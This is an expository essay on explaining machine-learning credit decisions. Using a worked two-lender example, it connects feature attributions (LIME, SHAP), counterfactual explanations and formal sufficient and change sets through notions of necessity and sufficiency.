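# Necessity and sufficiency as a common basis for feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

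## What do an importance score and a counterfactual explanation each say about one decision?

Lenders, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to help them decide about individual people. Such a model takes in facts about a person, called *features* (for a loan these might be income, debt, length of credit history and savings), and returns a number, the *score*. The institution compares the score with a threshold to reach a *decision* to approve or deny. A modern credit model may combine several hundred decision trees, so nobody can follow how the features lead to the decision, as they could with a short written rule. A bank that turns an applicant down therefore has to choose what to tell them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists options including the feature that mattered most and the change that would have reversed the decision.

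The two usual kinds of explanation for a decision are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its part in one output. A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered input, usually close to the original, that receives a different decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "If your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, we would have offered you the loan." SHAP, the best-known attribution method, is widely used in credit risk, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which also describes banks experimenting with language models that turn SHAP's numbers into prose for their staff. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses loan decisions as its main case for counterfactuals.

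### Two lenders and one applicant

We can compute both kinds of explanation by hand in a small invented example. A loan applicant has four faults: low income, high debt, a short credit history and small savings. Each feature is either faulty or sound, so there are sixteen possible applicants. Two lenders judge them by different rules.

- Lender A denies if income is low and (debt is high, or history is short and savings are small).
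- Lender B denies if income is low, or if debt is high and (history is short or savings are small).

Both lenders deny this applicant. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy formula of the same form as Lender A's rule for a similar purpose. Lender B's rule is Lender A's with "and" and "or" swapped throughout. Let the score be 1 when the condition for denial holds and 0 otherwise, with the threshold at one half. The score and the decision then carry the same information, unlike in a real model, where the score can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

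### Feature attributions: LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear near one input, and that people can understand a linear model.

The method begins by recoding the input as a row of ones and zeros. For tabular data the default, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes, is to cut each feature's range into bins that hold equal shares of the training data. A value gets a 1 if it falls in the same bin as the explained person's value and a 0 otherwise. LIME then generates many variants of the person, runs the model on each, and weights each variant by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. It keeps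 a limited number of features and fits a linear model g to the scores f by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where π_x(z) is the weight of variant z and z′ is its recoded form. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

For the two lenders, we can use all sixteen possible applicants as the variants. If they have equal weight, least squares gives income a coefficient of 5/8, debt 3/8, and history and savings 1/8 each at both lenders. These coefficients are sensitive to σ, however. If the weights fall off so steeply that effectively only the applicant and the four variants with one fault fixed count, income gets 1 and every other feature gets 0 at Lender A. At Lender B every feature gets 0, because fixing any single fault there doesn't change the outcome.

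Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were a heuristic choice, and looked to game theory for a principled one. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), rests on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here the features are the members and the score is the proceeds. Start from a *reference*, the input with which one wants to compare the applicant. Replace its values with the applicant's one feature at a time and note how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step generally depends on which features went before, so average it over every possible order. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

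$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of i when it is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. If the reference is a group of people, which SHAP calls the *background data*, v(S) is the average score over the group.

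The Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and they proved that only Shapley values combine it with two other conditions. The first is that an absent feature gets zero. The second is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. They also worked out which weights make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. With four features, a variant that keeps one or three of the applicant's values gets weight 1/4, a variant that keeps two gets 1/8, and the fit must pass exactly through the applicant and the reference. Variants that keep only one of the applicant's values therefore count as much as those that keep three, whereas LIME gives more weight to variants closer to the applicant.

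The uniqueness proof takes v as given, but v can be chosen in several ways. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a removal firm that hires every man and nobody else. In their population, nine applicants in ten are men, and all the good lifters are men. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it fills in a missing feature from people who match the applicant on the features already in place. For a man who is a good lifter, it gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, although lifting has no part in the rule. Filling in from the whole population gives 0.10 and 0, and filling in uniformly from all possible inputs gives 0.50 and 0. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded from such differences that the uniqueness result is meaningless as a defence of any one version. That seems right, and in practice a Shapley value means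 little unless one knows how missing features were filled in.

The reference for both lenders is a single applicant with no faults, whom both approve. The score therefore starts at 0 (approval) and ends at 1 (denial). Adding a fault never helps an applicant at either lender, so in each order exactly one fault changes the decision from approval to denial. A feature's Shapley value is the share of the 24 orders in which its fault changes the decision.

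At Lender A, if low income is added first, the lender still approves because no other fault is present. If it is added second, it changes the decision to a denial only when high debt came first, which happens in two of the six orders that put income second. If it is added third or fourth, it always changes the decision, because any two of the other faults meet the rest of the condition. The pattern is reversed at Lender B, where low income changes the decision unless the other faults have already produced a denial.

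| Place of income in the order | Decisive at Lender A | Decisive at Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Second | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Third | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Fourth | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All orders | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The same count gives debt six orders, and history and savings two each, at both lenders. The Shapley values are therefore the same for both: 7/12 for income, 3/12 for debt, 1/12 for history and 1/12 for savings. The averaging removes the difference between the two columns. Albini and colleagues report the same four values for their version of Lender A's rule.

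### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) considered how an applicant might use an explanation to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that none of these uses requires an account of the model's internal workings. They proposed an explanation that states the values of certain variables and the score the model returned, then gives other values for those variables that would have led to a different score with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible.

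To find such a change they keep the trained model fixed and search over inputs. For an applicant x and a target score y′, they look for the altered input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x').$$

The left-hand term penalises missing the target y′, and d penalises distance from the real applicant. In practice, the method alternates between solving for x′ and raising λ until the score is close enough to y′.

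The counterfactual then depends largely on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread around the median, and adding up the results. A change to a feature that varies a lot between people therefore adds less to the distance. Summing absolute changes also tends to favour counterfactuals that alter few features, which keeps the explanation short. They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they looked for changes that would raise the prediction to the average. Plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. The distance they recommend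 left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

There is usually more than one way across a threshold. Wachter and colleagues noted that repeated searches from random starting points may turn up several, and Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the objective. Their method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k at once by minimising

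$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}.$$

The determinant is larger when the counterfactuals are further apart. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1+d)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches one as they move apart. Unlike the loss used by Wachter and colleagues, DiCE's loss term, yloss, drops to zero once the score has cleared the threshold by a fixed margin, since pushing the score further would only require bigger changes from the applicant. Users can rule out changes they could never make, or limit how much a feature may change. The search still alters features as if they were independent, and the DiCE paper warns that it can recommend earning a higher degree while growing younger. DiCE filters out such results afterwards.

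A counterfactual is easier to check than an attribution, because you can run the model on the altered input and see whether the decision changes. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended, so one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

The search needs no optimiser for the two lenders because there are only sixteen inputs to try. Distance here is the number of features changed. At Lender A, the nearest counterfactual is the same applicant with a sound income and the other three faults unchanged. A diverse set would add two more, in which income stays low but the applicant reduces debt and improves either history or savings. At Lender B, no single change is enough, because the applicant needs a higher income and also either lower debt or improvements in both history and savings.

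### The same scores, different remedies

Suppose a loan officer at each bank reads out the Shapley values, and the applicant works on improving income, the feature with the largest one. A year later, income is sound and nothing else has changed. Lender A approves the loan, but Lender B rejects it again. Mothilal and colleagues had warned that changing the most important feature may not be enough to flip a decision, and the applicant cannot tell from the attribution which of the two lenders they are dealing with.

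Both explanations are correct, since the Shapley values are exact, given the reference, and the counterfactuals do reverse the decisions. Yet low income accounts for seven twelfths of both denials, while raising it reverses only Lender A's. The reason may be that a feature can matter in two different ways. Low income is necessary for a denial by Lender A and sufficient for one by Lender B.

Within a few months, three groups proposed building on that distinction and treating both attributions and counterfactuals as statements about how necessary and how sufficient a feature's value was. In November 2020, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, took their definitions from the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of single events. In March 2021, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box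 Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, proposed scores that require a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. The same month, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, proposed a framework meant to bring together logical, probabilistic and causal readings of necessity and sufficiency.

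## What does it mean for a feature to be necessary or sufficient for a decision?

### From logic to causes

In propositional logic, x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x. In this sense, low income is necessary for a denial by Lender A and sufficient for one by Lender B. These labels are all-or-nothing and describe a whole rule rather than one person's case. High debt, a short history and small savings are each neither necessary nor sufficient for a denial at either lender, although each can change a decision.

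One could soften the definitions by asking how often each implication holds. Watson and colleagues point out that logically equivalent statements can then hold to different degrees. For example, "Everyone whom Lender B denies has a low income" is equivalent to "Lender B approves everyone with a sound income", and both are false. Suppose each fault is present in half of applicants, independently of the others, so that the sixteen possible applicants are equally common. Lender B denies eleven of them, of whom eight have a low income, so the first statement holds for 8/11 of the people it covers. Lender B approves five of the eight applicants with a sound income, so the second holds for 5/8. Either fraction could be used to measure how necessary low income is for denial.

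Frequencies also do not separate causes from symptoms. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank where customers rent a safety deposit box only if they have savings above 1,000,000. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so in the data a box is sufficient for approval, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent one. An applicant needs to know what would happen if somebody changed a feature's value.

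### The but-for test and overdetermined decisions

The simplest causal definition is the but-for test, which is also used in law. It says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. We can apply it to a model by changing one feature, leaving the others as they are, and checking whether the decision changes. For the applicant with all four faults, the only cause the test identifies is low income at Lender A.

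At Lender B, the but-for test finds no cause, because fixing any one fault still leaves a ground for denial. Such a decision is *overdetermined*. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the problem with a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. The but-for test implies that neither caused the fire, which can't be right. Real credit decisions are probably often overdetermined, since weak applicants tend to be weak in several respects.

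### Actual causes

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed running the but-for test in altered circumstances. In a simplified version of their definition, a set of feature values is an *actual cause* of a decision if it meets three conditions.

1. The person has those values, and the model made that decision.
2. There is a set W of other features, and some values for them, such that with W at those values the decision stands if the person's values stay and changes if they change.
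3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The values given to W need not be the person's own. Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma apply the definition to a rule with three yes-or-no features, which returns 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5. Take a person with all three features at 1, whose sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2, so x₁ passes the plain but-for test. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers it only to 0.5, so the decision doesn't change. But if W contains x₃, set to 0, the sum is 0.5 when x₂ is 1 and 0.4 when x₂ is 0. So x₂ is an actual cause, and by symmetry so is x₃.

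All four faults are likewise actual causes of the denial at both lenders. Small savings are a cause even at Lender B, because savings decide the outcome when income and history are sound. The definition finds causes where the but-for test found none, but it does not distinguish income from savings, or one lender from the other.

Condition 2 as it stands also counts too many things as causes. Halpern recounts a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl in which one man loads another's gun, the second man never fires, and a third man shoots the prisoner. The first man counts as a cause of the death because he would have been one if the second man had fired and the third had not. The same can happen with a loan applicant who has low income and high debt but a sound history and savings. Lender B denies them on income alone, since it counts debt only alongside another fault. Yet if we use W to set income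 to sound and history to short, debt becomes decisive, so it counts as a cause under the definition.

Halpern and Pearl's updated version blocks this by requiring the decision to stay the same even when only some of the features in W move to their new values. Debt now fails the test, because Lender B would approve this person if income alone became sound. Mothilal and Tan use the original version.

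Halpern's 2015 modification is stricter because W may only hold features at their actual values, which rules out imagined circumstances. In the three-feature rule, x₁ remains a cause, while x₂ and x₃ are now a single joint cause, since both have to change. The lightning and the match form a joint cause in the same way. For the applicant with four faults, the causes at Lender A are low income, debt with history, and debt with savings. At Lender B they are income with debt, and income with history and savings. These are the same changes that the search for counterfactuals found earlier, because if features do not affect one another, holding some at their actual values just means leaving them alone.

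Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is right, only that it is useful. Which features count as causes also depends on how much of the mechanism one describes. Suppose Lender B's software checks income first and looks at debt only if income is sound. We can add a variable for whether the debt check produced a denial, which for this applicant it did not. If we hold that variable fixed and make income sound, the applicant gets the loan. Low income is then a cause by itself, and high debt is not a cause. Halpern's own example has the same structure. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Lending software that made both checks at once would reach the same decisions as Lender B's, so a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two programs.

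### Grading an explanation by alpha and beta

A cause isn't always an adequate explanation. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that the inquirer isn't yet certain of, but that would be an actual cause in every situation they consider possible. If a forest burns only when two arsonists both drop matches, each match is a cause of the fire, but an explanation has to include both.

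Mothilal and Tan adapt this to machine learning by treating the trained model as the causal mechanism and a person's circumstances as the context. They leave out the requirement that the inquirer should not already know the fact. Their *ideal explanation* is a set of feature values that satisfies four conditions:

- **Existence:** the values occur together with the decision in at least one context.
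- **Necessity:** whenever they do, some part of the set is an actual cause of the decision.
- **Sufficiency:** setting the features to these values produces the decision in every context.
- **Minimality:** no smaller part of the set satisfies the other three.

They call such explanations rare in practice, and note that no single feature is sufficient in the three-feature rule, though pairs are. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the sum is at least 0.5 whatever x₃ is, and x₁ and x₃ are also sufficient together. Any decision by a deterministic model has a sufficient set, because holding every feature fixed guarantees the decision, and one can then drop features until dropping any more would lose that guarantee. With real models, the more likely problem is that the set is too long to be useful.

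So they relax the two central conditions into probabilities over contexts:

$$\alpha=\Pr(x_j=a\text{ is a cause of }y^*\mid x_j=a,\;y=y^*),\qquad \beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a).$$

Here y\* is the decision to be explained, a is the person's value of feature j, and the arrow means setting the feature to that value. Alpha and beta measure the degree of necessity and sufficiency, respectively. An earlier measure similar to alpha is *explanatory power*, from Halpern and Pearl's theory, which *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) restates. In that theory, a fact can be a partial explanation, and its explanatory power is the probability, given the fact, that we are in a context where the explanation works.

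Alpha is of little use for single features under the original definition of a cause. W may contain all the other features, set to any values, so x_j = a counts as a cause in every relevant context as long as it makes the difference in one combination of the others. Alpha is therefore 1 for both income and savings. α_CF is more useful because it replaces "is a cause" with "is a but-for cause", and so measures how often changing the feature alone would change the decision. If all eight inputs to the three-feature rule are equally likely, α_CF is 1 for x₁ and 1/2 for each of the others, while beta is 3/4 for x₁ and 1/2 for each of the others.

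Beta's weakness is that it gives features credit for decisions that would have happened anyway. Suppose Lender B also asked for applicants' star signs but its rule ignored them. Since Lender B denies eleven of the sixteen possible applicants, the star sign would have a beta of 11/16. A short credit history, which does affect the decision, has an only slightly higher beta of 3/4.

Mothilal and Tan claim that counterfactual methods target alpha, because each counterfactual shows that the features it alters are jointly a but-for cause of the decision, and that attribution methods target beta. On their reading, LIME's regression estimates beta for the person's value minus beta for the alternative value. This holds for the version of LIME that weights all sixteen applicants equally. For low income, the difference is 5/8 − 0 at Lender A and 1 − 3/8 at Lender B, which both equal LIME's coefficient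 of 5/8. But beta itself is 5/8 at Lender A and 1 at Lender B, so a difference of betas is not quite a measure of sufficiency. Their looser argument about Shapley values is that these measure whether adding a feature produces the outcome, across all configurations of the other features, and compare the result with a base value.

Their example of how the two aims differ is a rule that returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the person has 1 for both. LIME and SHAP give x₁ much more weight because its coefficient is larger. A counterfactual can change the decision by lowering only x₁, to 0.88, or only x₂, to 0.49. If all values are equally likely, redrawing x₁ at random changes the decision 8/9 of the time, and redrawing x₂ changes it half the time. These are the features' necessity scores. A feature's sufficiency score is how often the decision stays the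 same when that feature is kept and the other is redrawn, which is 1/2 for x₁ and 1/9 for x₂. Both measures rank x₁ first, but x₂ has more than half of x₁'s necessity score and less than a quarter of its sufficiency score.

Those four fractions come from two experiments, because keeping x₁ while redrawing x₂ tests both the sufficiency of x₁ and the necessity of x₂. The same holds for any person and any split of the features into two groups. The more often the decision stays the same when one group changes, the more sufficient the other group is. A counterfactual generator can therefore estimate both measures, and Mothilal and Tan use one to test the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. For necessity, they let the generator change only the feature being tested and record the share of requested counterfactuals it finds. For sufficiency, they subtract the share it finds when that feature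 is fixed from the share it finds when every feature can change.

The sufficiency measure depends on how many counterfactuals one asks for. Lender A approves eleven of the sixteen possible applicants, three of whom have a low income. If one asks for three distinct counterfactuals, a thorough search finds three whether or not income may change, so low income has a sufficiency of 0. If one asks for eight, the search finds eight when income may change but only three when it is fixed, so the sufficiency is 5/8.

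### When features affect one another

Mothilal and Tan assume that one can change any feature without changing the rest, and they leave dependent features to later work. Beckers shows a problem with this assumption, using an example adapted from earlier work on recourse. A bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and an applicant's savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30% of income.

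Suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000. Savings come to 40,000 and the total to 250,000, so the bank approves the application. The income and deposit are sufficient in the sense Beckers calls *weak sufficiency*, because the savings follow from them. But if the applicant hears that income and deposit are enough and spends 20,000 of the savings, the total falls to 150,000 and the bank rejects the application. *Direct sufficiency* avoids this misunderstanding by requiring the outcome to follow whatever values the other variables take. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient. Beckers's own proposal, *strong sufficiency*, lies between the two. An explanation can rely on other variables but must include them, so that the applicant knows not to change them.

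Counterfactuals also depend on whether other features are held fixed. Suppose an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 misses the threshold. Income would have to rise above 100,000 if savings stayed fixed, but only above 85,000 if savings rose with income. The lower target is more useful, provided the explanation adds that savings must keep rising with income as before.

Beckers also defines actual causes differently from Halpern and Pearl, starting from sufficiency instead of the but-for test. A cause must be part of a sufficient explanation that contains nothing superfluous, and the alternative value must not have worked at least as well. Suppose an applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 50,000. The savings alone would have secured the loan, so income fails the but-for test. But an income of 250,000 guarantees approval whatever the savings, and an income of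 200,000 would not, so earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is a cause of the approval. An applicant who is thinking of changing jobs and spending the savings would want to know this.

The definition also gives the right answer in the case where the original version of Halpern and Pearl's definition failed. Suppose Lender B denies someone whose only faults are low income and high debt. Debt is not a cause, because it isn't in any minimal set of that person's values that guarantees denial. For the applicant with all four faults, every fault is in such a set.

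Beckers proves that if no feature affects another, the three kinds of sufficiency coincide, and so do the corresponding kinds of counterfactual dependence. Assuming this independence is harmless when explaining why a model returned a particular decision, because the model's inputs can be set at will. It is a serious limitation when the explanation is meant as advice. Beckers's remedy requires complete knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which few lenders would have, since they would need to know exactly how their applicants' savings depend on income.

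### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, had already put numbers on necessity and sufficiency, for uses such as deciding in court whether a drug caused a patient's death. Let x be low income and x′ sound income, and let y be denial and y′ approval. A subscript marks an intervention, so that y′ with the subscript x′ means that the lender would approve if income were made sound. The probabilities of necessity, of sufficiency, and of both together are

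$$PN=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad PS=P(y_x\mid x',y'),\qquad PNS=P(y_x,\,y'_{x'}).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of denied applicants with a low income who would have got the loan with a sound one. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of approved applicants with a sound income who would have been denied with a low one. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all applicants who would be denied with a low income and approved with a sound one.

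Each fault is present independently in half of applicants, so every combination of faults is equally likely and we can calculate the probabilities by counting. Lender A denies five of the eight possible applicants with a low income and would approve all five if their income were sound, so PN is 1. It approves all eight with a sound income and would deny five of them if their income were low, so PS is 5/8. Lender B denies all eight with a low income and would approve five of them if their income were sound, so PN is 5/8. It approves five of the eight with a sound income and would deny all five if their income were low, so PS is 1. At both lenders, income decides the outcome in five of the eight combinations of the other faults, so PNS is 5/8. The other faults work the same way.

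| Fault | PN, Lender A | PS, Lender A | PN, Lender B | PS, Lender B | PNS, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1 | 5/8 |
| High debt | 3/4 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Short history | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Small savings | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/8 |

Each lender's PN equals the other lender's PS. This is because swapping "and" with "or" in a rule has the same effect as swapping faults with sound values and denials with approvals, which turns a question about necessity into one about sufficiency. PNS is the same for both lenders, and its values equal the coefficients that LIME gave with equal weights.

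Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give formulas that confirm the counts. They apply if nothing confounds the feature with the outcome and the feature never pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, both of which hold here:

$$PNS=P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x'),\qquad PN=\frac{PNS}{P(y\mid x)},\qquad PS=\frac{PNS}{P(y'\mid x')}.$$

For low income at Lender B, P(y|x) is 1 and P(y|x′) is 3/8, so PN and PNS are both 5/8 and PS is 1. In general, the three quantities also satisfy PNS = P(x,y)·PN + P(x′,y′)·PS. At Lender A, this gives 5/16 × 1 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/8. With only records of past decisions and no model to run, it may only be possible to put bounds on the three quantities.

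Pearl's PS avoids the weakness of Mothilal and Tan's beta, which covers everyone, including people whom the lender would deny regardless. PS covers only people who currently have the other feature value and the other outcome, so the star sign has a PS of 0.

When an effect is overdetermined, a cause can be sufficient without being necessary. Pearl describes two perfectly accurate riflemen who both fire at a prisoner if the court orders an execution, which it does with probability 1/2. For the first rifleman's shot, the probability of necessity (PN) is 0, because the second would have killed the prisoner anyway, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1. On Pearl's interpretation, PS reflects the presence of a process capable of producing the effect, and PN reflects the absence of other processes that would have produced it regardless. Pearl argues that an explanation needs both. Oxygen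 is necessary for a fire, so a test of necessity alone would count the oxygen in a room as an explanation. A test of sufficiency alone would excuse a gunman who hit someone from 1,000 metres, because shots from that distance usually miss.

These probabilities are averages over a group, so they can be misleading when applied to an individual. Low income has a PN of 5/8 at Lender B, but the applicant with all four faults would gain nothing by fixing income alone. If the group is restricted to people who share all of that applicant's features, PN falls to 0 and the calculation reduces to the but-for test.

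### One quantity under four names

A rejected applicant is likely to ask how probable it is that changing a feature's value would have led to approval. The researchers discussed here can all express that probability, but they disagree on whether to call it necessity or sufficiency.

Suppose an applicant with low income was denied. The probability that sound income would have led to approval, P(y′ with x′ | x, y), is Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) of low income for denial. It is also the probability of sufficiency (PS) of sound income for approval. Galhotra and colleagues use the second description because they treat approval as the outcome to be produced. They report the sufficiency score of the better value for denied applicants and use the necessity score only for approved ones. Watson and colleagues likewise describe Pearl's necessity as the sufficiency of the opposite factor for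 the opposite outcome. Their own probability of necessity is instead the share of cases with a given outcome in which the factor was present, which was 8/11 for low income among Lender B's denials.

With the same population of applicants, every row of the table below has the value 1 at Lender A and 5/8 at Lender B.

| Source | Name of the quantity | Value it describes | Decision it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
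| Mothilal and Tan | Necessity (α_CF) | Low income | Denial |
| Pearl | Probability of necessity (PN) | Low income | Denial |
| Galhotra and colleagues | Sufficiency score | Sound income | Approval |
| Watson and colleagues | Probability of sufficiency (PS) | Sound income | Approval |

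## How do the minimal reasons for a decision determine the minimal changes that would reverse it?

Necessity and sufficiency can be defined without probabilities when the question is about a single decision and the model's rule can be examined. Researchers in *formal explainability* use automated logical reasoning to find sets of an applicant's values that guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are, and sets of features that could reverse it if they changed. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that a full list of either kind of set determines the full list of the other.

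### Sufficient sets and change sets

Let v be the applicant's values and κ(x) the decision for an input x. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives the standard definitions. A set S of features is sufficient if every input that shares the applicant's values on S gets the same decision:

$$\forall x:\ \bigl(x_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\in S\bigr)\Rightarrow \kappa(x)=\kappa(v).$$

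A set C can change the decision if some input that matches the applicant everywhere outside C gets a different one:

$$\exists x:\ \bigl(x_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\notin C\bigr)\ \text{and}\ \kappa(x)\neq\kappa(v).$$

A *minimal sufficient set* is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. A *minimal change set* is a set that can change the decision and contains no smaller set that can. The literature calls these abductive explanations (AXps) and contrastive explanations (CXps), respectively. A minimal set need not have the fewest features possible, so minimal sets for the same decision can differ in size.

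A sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, because fewer inputs then match it. A set of features that can change the decision can also still do so when another feature is added. Marques-Silva points out that one can therefore find a minimal set by trying to remove features one at a time, without checking every subset. For the applicant with all four faults at Lender A, we can remove savings and then history from the full set, because low income and high debt already guarantee a denial. Removing either of the remaining two would lose that guarantee, so {income, debt} is minimal. Removing debt first leads to {income, history, savings} instead.

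### The hitting-set duality

A set *hits* another if they share at least one member. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal change set, and vice versa. They derived this from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct proof.

1. Hold the features in S fixed and let all the others vary. Either the decision never changes, and S is sufficient, or it changes at least once, and the features outside S can change it. So S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S cannot change the decision.
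2. Suppose S is sufficient. If it missed some minimal change set, that change set would lie entirely outside S, and the features outside S could change the decision. Step 1 rules this out, so S hits every minimal change set.
3. Suppose S is not sufficient. The features outside S can then change the decision, and removing the superfluous ones leaves a minimal change set that S misses.
4. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every minimal change set, so the minimal ones are the same too.
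5. For the other direction, step 1 also means that C can change the decision exactly when the features outside C are not sufficient. The same argument then works with the two kinds of set exchanged.

Each of Lender A's change sets contains at least one feature from each of its sufficient sets, {income, debt} and {income, history, savings}. Income is in both, so it forms a change set alone. A change set without income needs debt from the first set and either history or savings from the second.

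| | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Lender A | {income, debt}, {income, history, savings} | {income}, {debt, history}, {debt, savings} |
| Lender B | {income}, {debt, history}, {debt, savings} | {income, debt}, {income, history, savings} |

The two families swap between the lenders for the same reason that Pearl's PN and PS did.

A single reason, however, does not determine a remedy. "Your income is low" is a complete reason for Lender B's denial, but the applicant can infer from it only that every remedy includes a higher income. To learn what else must change, they need the other two reasons.

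### Relevant and necessary features

Someone checking a model might ask whether a sensitive feature occurs in at least one explanation, or whether an uninteresting one occurs in every explanation. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) study both questions in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *necessary* if it belongs to every one.

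A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set or, equivalently, to some minimal change set. Removing a feature from a minimal sufficient set leaves a set that is no longer sufficient, so some minimal change set contains none of the remaining features. The original sufficient set shares at least one feature with that change set, which must be the removed feature. The same argument with the two kinds of set swapped proves the converse.

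A feature is necessary exactly when it forms a change set by itself. A necessary feature belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so it hits them all, and by the duality, changing it alone can change the decision. Conversely, if changing a feature alone can change the decision, that feature must be in every sufficient set. Logical necessity is thus the but-for test applied to one feature. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, includes an example whose sufficient sets have the same pattern as Lender A's. The necessary feature in that example is the one in income's position.

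At Lender A, income is necessary and the other three features are relevant but not necessary. At Lender B, all four are relevant and none is necessary, which is the overdetermined case again. The star sign that Lender B might ask for is irrelevant. High debt is also irrelevant if the applicant's only other fault is low income, which agrees with Beckers's definition of a cause. Marques-Silva reports cases in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

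### Many reasons for one decision

Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to list all the minimal sets of both kinds for individual predictions on six public datasets, with models of 50 boosted decision trees per class. On the German credit data, an applicant had on average 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 minimal change sets. On another loan dataset, the averages were 1.8 and 2.0. Change sets were shorter, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features across datasets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient sets. Listing all the sets took about 17 seconds per prediction on the German data and three seconds or less on the others.

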